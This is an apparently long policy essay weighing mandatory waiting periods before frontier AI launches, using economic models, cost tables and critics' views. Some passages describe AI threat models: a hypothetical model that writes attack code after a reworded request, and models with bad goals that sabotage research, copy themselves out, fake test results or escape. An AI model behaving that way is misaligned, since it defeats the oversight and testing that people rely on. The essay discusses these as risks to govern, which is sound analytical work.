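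Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving both sides a better model at the same time speeds both up, but attackers still tend to have an exploit before users have installed the patch. Early access lets defenders use the new model while attackers have only the old one.

Landolt and colleagues examined four successive steps between models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. For each step, they drew 150 sets of plausible capabilities and calculated the laboratory's best choice. Giving defenders early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In the main calculation for that step, which involved two software flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per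 weekly round.

This means that a laboratory like the one in the model, which has no competitors and counts the defenders' welfare as part of its own payoff, might choose a delay far longer than most of the proposed waits even without a law. The capability figures come from a panel of five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1. Nobody could observe the cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 0.05 a week, on a scale where a fully exposed exploit does damage of 1 a week. They leave competition between laboratories to future work.

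A rival would raise that cost. At 0.05 a week, the 24-week head start costs the laboratory 1.2 and brings a welfare gain of 3.48. At about 0.145 a week, the head start would be no better than an immediate public launch, and a laboratory that expects a competitor to take its customers may well face a cost that high. A uniform wait lowers the cost for the first D days, because no competitor can use them to get ahead. So *The Oracle's Gambit* gives a reason to delay, and an equal delay would make it easier for a company to act on that reason.

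A waiting period helps defenders only if it applies to public launch and gives trusted partners earlier access. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, withholding the new model from both attackers and defenders gives defenders no advantage.

### What the argument needs

An equal delay has to bind every serious rival, including foreign developers, who need separate treatment. Suppose a third developer outside the law finishes training on day 20, tests for 10 days and launches on day 30. A and B are still in their 45-day wait, and A launches second, 15 days later. Without the law, A could have tested for 14 days and launched first by a narrow margin.

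The case for an equal delay also assumes that companies gain an advantage by releasing first, which Askell and colleagues admit may not be true. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and see how regulators react, and some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Where they do, companies have little reason to skip tests to release sooner, and a mandatory wait mostly adds delay.

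In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the market by 2.5. At the same rate, A's five-day lead would improve its odds by just over 1%, and launching thirty days behind instead of five days ahead would change them by about 9%. A company might accept that loss to allow a proper test. But Gan models a race for commercial leadership once AI surpasses the best human experts, and chose the value behind this estimate to reproduce an assumed speed of racing. It doesn't measure what a launch date is worth today. If big customers sign with whoever has the best model in a given month, a few days could matter far more.

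The wait matters most when the leaders are close together. In the example, a developer with a lead of more than 35 days can run a full 45-day test without any law and still launch before a rival that tests for 10. With a lead between 15 and 35 days, it can do the same if the law requires a 30-day wait. If the lead is smaller, like A's, the required wait has to be longer than 30 days. A legislator would therefore want to know how far apart the leading companies usually are and how long good tests take.

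The clock also has to start at the same actual stage of development for everyone. If B could start a 45-day clock 35 days before it finished training, it could launch 10 days after finishing, as it would have without the law. Preventing this is an enforcement problem.

### Why a company might leave the time unused

The example shows how much testing A could do, but not whether A would do it. Tests take computing power and skilled staff that the company could use for its next model, and a waiting period doesn't make either cheaper.

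A more awkward problem is that testing may reveal a reason for further delay. Suppose A runs tests during a 45-day wait, B will launch on day 50, and each remaining flaw would take A 30 days to fix. If A finds a flaw on day 15, it finishes the repair on day 45 and launches on time. If it finds one on day 40, the repair lasts until day 70, and B launches 20 days before A. A company that cared only about its place in the launch order would test hard for the first 20 days and then stop.

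The wait thus encourages useful early testing, but it does less to encourage the search for problems that take weeks to appear. Some of Mythos Preview's worst behaviour took that long to appear, and staff found it only through monitored use.

Companies do have reasons to keep looking for problems during a delay, since a serious failure after launch can lose them customers, bring lawsuits and invite harsher regulation. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI than in most industries, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Outside testers lose no market share when they find a problem on day 40. This makes the suggestion from Shevlane and colleagues more valuable, because a company can't leave the whole minimum period idle if it includes outsiders' access to the model. Evidence on past releases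 is needed to show how companies have actually used delays.

### The race to finish training

A's lead has been fixed in the example so far, but companies compete over that too. Without a law, a developer can launch earlier by cutting its tests or by finishing training sooner. If a mandatory wait starts at the end of training, only finishing sooner helps, so the competitive pressure shifts to training. If B drops six days of safety work from its training, it finishes one day before A instead of five days after, and launches first without breaking the law.

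Companies may also postpone tests. Developers now test snapshots while training is still going on, and they lose a day in the race for every day those tests hold up training. Running the same tests during the waiting period wouldn't set them back, so they have a reason to wait until then. The postponement may not matter for a danger that arises only when the public gets the model. It matters more if the model could do damage during training or internal use, because the company would discover the problem later.

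In Gan's model, safety requirements that leave companies free to choose their research speed have a similar weakness. Without a rule, three competing laboratories put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule makes every laboratory raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the laboratories respond by putting the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. A common limit on capability research, set at the level that is best for the laboratories as a group, lowers it to 6%. Gan took the starting 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the differences between these results are more informative than the percentages themselves.

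Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for the same reason. The accord, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. A wait before public launch doesn't limit research speed either. Amodei's proposed wait comes closer to doing so, because it restricts the use of a new model to build the next one. With an equal delay, A may start using its model for research on day D and B on day L + D, so the lead again stays the same.

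*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would hold back without government intervention. In the model, each company chooses how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low, but when it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable and they can sustain holding back.

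Between these extremes, each company will do whatever it expects the other to do, either hold back or race. Both would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows briefly while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. A common rule on development would help companies most in this middle range, since it would move them to an outcome they already prefer.

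A wait before launch could make that outcome harder to reach. Fudenberg and Koh also considered the case where companies can see each other's models only after a fixed lag between development and release. A company that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint survives only if the lag is short enough. In the earlier example, a 45-day wait would lengthen B's lag from 10 days to 45, and A would learn of B's progress five weeks later.

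The obvious remedy is to tell rivals when each clock starts, so that they learn of a new AI model at the end of its training. This could make disaster more likely, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a team that discovers a close rival cuts its precautions. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and 67% if they know everything. But those teams choose their precautions once, for a single race, and can't react to each other. Companies that release several AI models a year can watch each other and respond, which is closer to the situation Fudenberg and Koh analyze, where openness about internal AI models makes restraint easier to sustain.

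## The view that a fixed wait is too weak

A fixed wait guarantees all companies the same time for testing, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be at the end. Several critics who share the fear of a race therefore consider it too weak. Some would give an authority the power to refuse a release. Others worry more about what companies do with their newest models in-house, which a wait before launch does not affect, and some want the companies to stop altogether.

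### Passing time and passing a test

Heron is the hypothetical model that writes attack code when a user rewords a forbidden request. Under a 60-day wait, its maker could launch it unrepaired on day 60. Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, wants a mandatory review before every frontier launch to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" A model that failed would stay off the market. Sexton points out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology, though the comparison with cars is weak because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Refusals would be temporary and reversible where possible, so a developer could repair its model and try again.

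Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, lists similar minimum conditions in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It wants the government to set the safety standards because, it says, each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Testers would establish which dangerous abilities a model has before its public release. A model with such abilities could still launch if it had adequate safeguards. Heron could therefore launch despite its ability to write attack code, but only after the company closed the hole in its safeguards.

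A bill in Congress would partly address this concern. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, licensed private auditors would examine AI companies. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill still doesn't require anyone to decide before a launch whether the model should be released.

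An approval rule could also give companies a better reason to look for flaws. In the earlier example of a 45-day wait, a company that cared only about its launch date had no reason to search after day 20, because a flaw found on day 40 would take until day 70 to fix. Suppose instead that an authority finishes its own tests on day 45, and that the company must report what it finds and may not release a model with a known flaw. If the company searches late and finds the flaw, it launches on day 70, a delay of 25 days. If it doesn't search, the authority may find the flaw on day 45, and the repair then delays the launch by 30 days, to day 75. If the authority catches such flaws with probability q, not searching delays the launch by 30q days on average, so searching leads to a shorter delay only when q is above 5/6.

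Approval depends heavily on good tests. An authority that caught half of these late flaws would keep some dangerous models off the market, but it would not persuade this company to look for them.

It also depends on an agreed standard, and none exists. The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on assessed risk would be the best rule if officials ran it well, because it would hold companies back only when doing so reduced the danger. As an example, it suggests that a company might have to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. The Federal Aviation Administration, by comparison, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group concedes that its figure is enormously high, and based it on what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

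Without such a standard, officials would have to make contested judgment calls, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, regards as unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. Lifland, who belongs to the AI Futures Project, would still give the government the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. In earlier proposals, the group warned that companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and that a government could use its discretion against a company it disliked.

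Sexton also admits the danger of political misuse and the risk of delay, since AI companies ship models every few months while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. But Sexton thinks officials already exercise this kind of discretion without rules. The US directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 followed a report of a jailbreak by another company, and Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability. The case is a good argument for putting the power into a statute, but it also supports a fixed wait, which leaves officials much less to decide.

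A fixed wait could also start sooner than an approval system, which needs tests, a pass mark and an authority with far more capacity than CAISI has. ARI concedes that no private market for independent assurance exists yet, so the government would have to do the checking at first. Congress could impose a minimum wait immediately and add a power of refusal when the tests are good enough to support one. Until then, the wait would protect the public from hurried testing, but a company could still test properly, ignore the result and release the model.

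### Later launches or fewer launches

A fixed wait before launch delays each model but doesn't make launches less frequent. If a developer finishes a new model every 50 days and has been launching each one immediately, a 30-day wait moves its launches from days 50, 100 and 150 to days 80, 130 and 180. That is enough if the aim is to give each model time for tests, but it doesn't give society longer to adapt between jumps in ability, because the launches are still 50 days apart.

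A mandatory wait slows the rate of new models only if it holds up work on the next one. Suppose a company needs 180 days to get from one finished model to the next, and a 60-day wait before internal use stops all work on the next model. Each generation then takes 240 days, so the company produces new models at three-quarters of the old rate. The delays accumulate, so the fifth new model arrives after 1,200 days instead of 900.

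Work continues during the wait because researchers still have the previous model and their own skills. If they work at a fraction f of the speed they would reach with the new model, they complete 60f days' worth of work during a 60-day wait, so each generation takes 180 + 60(1 − f) days.

| Speed of work during the wait | Generation with a 60-day wait | Fall in rate | Generation with a 14-day wait | Fall in rate |
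|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 240 days | 25% | 194 days | 7% |
| Half speed | 210 days | 14% | 187 days | 4% |
| Nine-tenths speed | 186 days | 3% | 181 days | 1% |

The value of f depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. If the new model makes the company's research only 10% faster, f is about 0.9 and the rule hardly matters. If AI does most of the research and each new model doubles its speed, f is 0.5. The same wait also has a larger effect on shorter generations. When f is 0.5, a 60-day wait adds 30 days, which lengthens a 180-day generation by a sixth and a 60-day generation by half. So a wait before internal use slows research most when AI is speeding it up most, as the AI Futures Project expected.

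Estimates of the total delay are still modest. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. For two earlier milestones, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by two and four weeks, respectively. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high and generously assumes that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

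The forecasting model gives an even smaller effect for another of Anthropic's voluntary steps, the six-week postponement of its next pretraining run. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects the estimate is slightly too low. Pretraining stops for six weeks, but other research continues, and the company can use what it learns when the run begins.

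Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but they estimate that a 60-day wait would add only about 126 days of delay, or 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting. At that ratio, a full year of delay would need a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be somewhat longer, because the return seems to fall as the wait grows. Each day of a 14-day wait adds about 2.6 days of delay.

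Some members of the AI Futures Project would rather restrict computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of it that companies use to make models more capable, with the rest going to customers, safety research and similar work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI research by AI accelerates very rapidly, by a year. Unlike a waiting period, a cap also slows research that uses the previous model. Larsen and Dean still think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

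In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge caps on AI R&D compute to be about as good as waits or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more long-term benefits. They consider the difference small enough that campaigners should support whichever measure is more likely to pass.

### The model inside the company

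A company still has its model during a waiting period. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars, toys and medical devices. But a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before anyone outside the company has access. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it in secret, and a model with goals of its own could sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company.

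Theft is especially hard to undo. A company can stop staff from using a model, or withdraw it from customers, but as long as it stores the weights, somebody may steal them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore wants developers to secure their weights before training more powerful models, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, because release can give many people dangerous knowledge. On this view, a wait before launch is worth having but addresses only part of the danger.

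Amodei would restrict internal use because the most dangerous acceleration could happen there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, he argued that capabilities had advanced so fast since about the summer that companies needed to slow them for risk prevention to keep up. A company could reach what he calls full RSI without launching anything, so no rule about launches would stop it. Amodei would also require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a frontier model or using one internally.

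*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) goes further and argues that delaying public release alone could make matters worse. A company uses its best model to build a better one, and a model with bad goals could pass them on. If the successor is powerful enough to take over, then by the time officials consider its release, it may be able to fake its test results, outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it, or escape. It is safer to intervene before the company lets the earlier model do the research. A longer delay also leaves everyone outside the company knowing less about what AI can do and gives the AI's owners more power.

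This gap grows with the length of the wait. If the developer with a new model every 50 days launches each one immediately, the public always has its latest model. Under a 30-day wait, the company has a better model than the public for 30 days out of every 50. Under a 60-day wait, it always has at least one better model, and it has two for ten days out of every 50.

The harm from such a gap has to be weighed against the harm a delay prevents. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that postponing a launch probably reduces misuse in the short term. It adds that an early launch lets rivals use the new model for their own research or distil it, which may be the largest cost. It tentatively concludes that the benefits of release outweigh these costs, and that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the calculation by Landolt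 and colleagues, in which software defenders benefited from a 24-week head start. The two differ mainly over whether attacks in the next few months are a greater danger than one company having AI far ahead of everybody else's.

A 30-day wait keeps the public only a sixth of a generation behind when a generation takes 180 days, but it would keep them a full generation behind if AI research sped up until a generation took 30. A law could avoid this by setting a longer wait for internal research than for launch. With 30 days before launch and 60 before research use, the public would have each new model a month before the company could use it to build the next. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends releasing models to the public before using them for internal research, at least when the models are close to automating AI research. Companies could still use the model for other work in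 the meantime.

### The demand to stop

Häggström, a mathematician who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks no change to the length of the wait would be enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. Amodei's September essay seemed to him to suggest slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day pledge, he revised that figure to 85.

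Häggström calculates what Anthropic's pledge would achieve by supposing that the company loses control of AI six generations after recursive self-improvement takes off. If the company makes no progress during each 14-day wait, the pledge delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions favourable to Anthropic, since six generations may be too many and research would continue during the waits. If research continued at half speed, the delay would be 42 days, close to the 37 that Gould and Bostock get from a much more detailed model.

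The same multiplication gives 360 to 540 days for the legal wait that Amodei wants, roughly the year or more he hoped for. But that result depends on research stopping completely during each wait, which the proposal doesn't require. If research continued at half speed, the result would be 180 to 270 days.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do, a position known as "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The argument from racing predicts that a company that stops alone will lose its place and the others will launch at about the same time as they would have anyway. This is a serious objection to stopping unilaterally. Supporters can answer that a leading company's decision to stop could persuade governments to restrain the rest, but a model of launch dates is little help in judging that political prediction. Häggström's own argument doesn't depend on the prediction,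 because his objection is moral.

Amodei rejects a stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that a careful company improves the whole industry by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For instance, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the same practices.

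Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, attacks the strategy behind Amodei's proposals. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't think the same care will be enough for superintelligence. To lead on safety, Anthropic has to compete in building more capable AI, which encourages its rivals to build faster too. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's standards "still woefully inadequate". Amodei also accepts that a company in second place can influence the others to some extent.

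The disagreement is largely about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that no country can get those years by acting alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports a similar call from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

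If Christiano is right about the dates, a four-month delay would be a proportionally large gain but would probably end too early. His pause, like approval, ends when developers meet a condition, and nobody can know in advance how long that will take. If Amodei is right that another year or two would greatly reduce the risk, a waiting period is much closer to what is needed, though the version he proposes would have to be considerably longer.

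### Whether a small rule can grow

Supporters of a modest wait can reply that it is easier to pass than a pause and that lawmakers can lengthen it later. Both Amodei and annawang provide for this. Lifland wants a longer period from the start but calls the effect of even 14 days "non-negligible", and sees value in Anthropic practising the technique. A company that has tried to separate capabilities research from other work for two weeks will know more about how to do it for three months.

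The reply is strongest for a wait that already covers internal use, which an agency could lengthen from 60 days to nine months by changing a number. A wait before launch is a much less useful start. Officials can see whether a company has launched a model, but to restrict internal research they must define it and find out what the company's computers are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that even a delay of internal use needs audited records of computing power, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. A launch rule would not create such records. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges that delaying launches could still make later restrictions politically easier, and says that people who support it for that reason should say so.

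The AI Futures Project would mostly start with a broad restriction and narrow it later. Its simplest option is a temporary pause in improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Narrower rules, such as limits on research computing or on assessed risk, would replace the pause as officials learned to administer them. This order makes sense because a total ban is easier to check than a partial one, but it is politically difficult because lawmakers would have to accept the most expensive measure first.

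Whether a modest rule could be strengthened later also depends on its other terms. If an agency reviewed the length of the wait once a year, two 180-day generations would pass between decisions, and more if research sped up. If a federal law also prevented states from going further, its short wait would be the longest that any American company had to observe. ARI therefore opposes letting a weak federal law override any state rule on frontier AI. Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei's strategy but agrees with him that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

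## The view that a mandatory wait would do harm at home

Other critics think even a mandatory wait would go too far. The most prominent is David Sacks, who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He mostly attacks approval rules, or AI regulation in general, so some of his points apply better than others to a fixed wait.

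### Rules that large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, for example by asking for requirements that they can meet and smaller rivals can't. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). In March 2026 he said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release new models, though the conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that he thought its motives might be ideological rather than commercial.

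He renewed the charge after Amodei's essay of November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him as saying the plan consists of "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He thinks it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build for themselves. Investors in start-ups have made similar complaints for years. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), whose business depends on the success of small technology companies, called bad government policy the greatest threat to those companies in *The Little Tech Agenda*.

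Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company asking everyone to slow down is currently ahead. An equal delay benefits the leading company because it preserves the order of launches.

Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that it is not acting purely out of self-interest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed training for six weeks, which bound none of its rivals, and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company can be sincere and still ask for a rule that protects it, so the effect on smaller companies needs to be checked separately.

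### Sixty days for a rich company and a poor one

A waiting period requires very little paperwork, but it delays release, and a company with no product on sale has to cover its expenses from savings while it waits.

A hypothetical newcomer has raised $1.8 billion, spends $150 million a month and has nothing to sell until its first model is ready. Its money will last twelve months. If training takes nine, it has three months left to launch, win customers and raise more money. A 60-day wait would use up two of those months and $300 million. The company could cut its spending during the wait, but it would still have to pay its researchers, and it has probably signed contracts for its computers.

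Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, it would take in about $10.7 billion from existing models during a 60-day wait, which would postpone only the additional revenue from the new model. Anthropic may well lose more money from the delay than the newcomer would, but the loss does not threaten its survival.

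The newcomer knows the length of the wait in advance and can prepare for it, but it needs to raise $2.1 billion instead of $1.8 billion, about a sixth more. That makes entry harder, and in a market with only a handful of serious competitors, losing even one newcomer would matter.

Amodei replies that most small companies would never come under the rule. He says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn reports that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or cover only the most advanced models. This largely answers Sacks's point about custom models. An insurer that adapts an existing model to read claims has not advanced the frontier, so under a capability threshold it could update its model every week without waiting.

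The choice of threshold matters more for the newcomer. It has no revenue, so a revenue threshold would exempt it even if its first model were the most capable in the world. It could launch immediately while Anthropic waited 60 days, which would restore the pressure that an equal delay is supposed to remove. A capability threshold would keep the delay equal but would cover the newcomer as soon as it became a serious competitor. A legislator therefore can't fully protect new competitors and also keep the wait equal. The capture argument is weak as a defence of small companies in general, but much stronger as a defence of the few that might catch up with the leaders.

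Exemptions also carry safety risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A customised model may be much more dangerous than the original without being more capable, so a rule based on capability alone would miss it.

### A "DMV for AI"

In August 2026, Sacks said he feared "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long waits. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and a handicap in competing with China. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replies that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. He adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there faces more regulation than the federal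 government imposes on OpenAI or Anthropic. He concedes that large chains probably find compliance easier. The restaurant comparison is not very reassuring, though, because very few people can afford to train a frontier model, compared with the thousands who can afford to open a restaurant.

Sacks's objection to queues applies to a requirement for agency approval, not to a fixed wait. If an agency can review ten models a year and receives fifteen, the backlog grows by five every year. Under a fixed wait, each model is delayed for the same length of time, however many others are waiting.

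A related charge is that the leading companies want to "form a cartel". In his September essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety and coordinate a slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves if they thought it necessary, and to stop asking for anything in return. Sacks suggested that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. About a week later, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the main US antitrust law. The consumers alleged that the companies had agreed to slow AI, and cited the companies' public statements as evidence.

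The lawsuit shows the legal risk in what Sacks recommends. A company that obeys a waiting period set by Congress doesn't need to agree on anything with its rivals, so it should face much less of this risk. Customers would still get new models later than in an open race, whether a law or a cartel caused the delay.

### What the public loses while it waits

The cost of that delay depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose it is worth v dollars a day more to its users than the best model they already have. A wait of D days costs them v × D dollars. If a company finishes a new model every T days, its users lose 365 × v × D / T dollars a year.

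Nobody can observe v directly, but Anthropic's sales give a rough idea of its size. The company's revenue rose from a rate of $47 billion a year in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, an increase of about $49 million a day. New models did not cause all of that growth, and customers presumably value what they buy at more than its price. The table below uses $50 million a day only as an illustration. Its last column shows how large a disaster would have to be to justify the wait if the extra time lowered the chance of that disaster by one percentage point per model.

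| Wait before launch | Cost per model | Yearly cost with a model every 180 days | Yearly cost with a model every 60 days | Harm that would balance it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $9.1 billion | $150 billion |
| 60 days | $3.0 billion | $6.1 billion | $18.3 billion | $300 billion |
| 90 days | $4.5 billion | $9.1 billion | $27.4 billion | $450 billion |

Doubling the wait doubles the loss, and tripling the number of models triples it, provided each model is as large an improvement as before. If a company merely splits one large improvement into three small ones, v falls to a third and the yearly loss stays the same. The loss therefore rises with the speed of progress rather than the number of launches, and it would be highest when supporters most want a wait.

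To justify the wait, the harm from a disaster would have to be at least v × D divided by the reduction in the chance of disaster. If a 30-day wait lowered that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the disaster would have to cost at least $1.5 trillion. A pandemic could cost that much, but most frauds and software failures could not. The wait is therefore probably a loss for a model that can't contribute to a very large disaster, which is another argument for a narrow capability threshold. If the company doesn't use the time, no plausible harm would be large enough to justify the wait.

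A wait could also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If a disease kills 1,000 people a day and a wait delays its cure by 60 days, 60,000 more people die. A wait before launch would delay the cure only if the researchers had no earlier access to the model. A wait before research use could lead to more deaths, because it would also delay later models.

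Delay can also leave software open to attack. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and defenders can't use a model that hasn't been released. The British government began to examine this risk after the US directive against Fable 5 in June 2026. According to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarises, the episode raised concerns that even brief delays could hurt productivity and leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled attacks.

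Supporters of a wait can answer that trusted partners should receive the model first, which Landolt and colleagues found usually helps defenders. But if attackers can already use a rival's model of similar strength, the wait holds back only the defenders who are not partners. A law could cover that case with an emergency exception like the one annawang proposes for internal use.

### Who has the model in the meantime

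Early access for partners reduces the harm from a delay, but it adds to the concern, raised by the entrepreneur Danielle Fong in June 2026, that developers and governments would hold capable models that the public does not have. Sacks makes the same point when he calls frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". The investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of wanting a future in which only it and the US government decide who can use very powerful AI. Baker based this partly on a remark others had attributed to Amodei, and Anthropic called the story "complete and utter nonsense".

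The objection doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. During a 60-day wait, a developer can use its new model to write software, plan its business or look for weaknesses in other companies' products. Officials with access can learn what the model does. A large bank might receive the model as a trusted partner while a small competitor waits for the launch.

Much of this inequality exists without any law. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A waiting period would widen the gap only if it held back a model that its developer would have launched sooner. Anthropic chose not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public, so a 60-day wait before public launch would have changed nothing for ordinary users.

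Lawmakers could also restrict every partner to cybersecurity work, as Anthropic did, so that a bank could use the model to fix its systems but not to design new products. Amodei's proposed wait avoids most of the objection because it restricts the developer's research rather than the launch.

### A fixed wait that officials can extend

A fixed wait tells a company when it may launch, but the company loses that certainty if an official can extend the wait. The newcomer that raised an extra $300 million for a 60-day wait would need another $300 million for each possible extension of the same length. If it couldn't raise that much, a single extension might bankrupt it before anyone had shown that its model was dangerous, while Anthropic could fund itself from its existing sales. The power to extend the wait therefore adds to the burden on newcomers, even if officials use it rarely and in good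 faith.

This worry applies to Amodei's plan because he would let an agency extend the wait. Congress could reduce the danger by allowing only one 30-day extension, requiring the agency to publish its reasons, and letting the company release the model without approval once the time ran out. OpenAI's proposed deadline for CAISI already includes that last rule. These limits would deny Sexton and other supporters of approval much of what they want, since a company could still release a model with a known flaw on day 90 instead of day 60. The limits might also protect companies from improvised interventions like the one against Fable 5, but only if the statute restricted the other powers officials could use to intervene.

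### Liability instead of a wait

Sacks thinks the law already has a better tool in product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its defective products cause. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending that they need an approval process "that supersedes product liability". Marshall is no ally of Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue, because large technology companies have for decades left other people to bear the harm caused by what they build.

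Sacks also found common ground with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who warned that AI companies could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe technology. In a Bloomberg interview described in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sacks said companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should not bargain over it. He was open to transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors were truly independent of the companies.

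Liability has an advantage over a fixed waiting period because it adjusts to the model. Suppose a flaw would cause $10 billion of harm, the company expects to pay for all of it, and each day of delay costs the company $5 million. The company should then keep testing as long as another day lowers the chance of that harm by more than 0.05 percentage points. It would launch a harmless model immediately and hold back a dangerous one for as long as testing was useful. Disclosure would help the courts, since published test results and audits show what a company knew before it launched.

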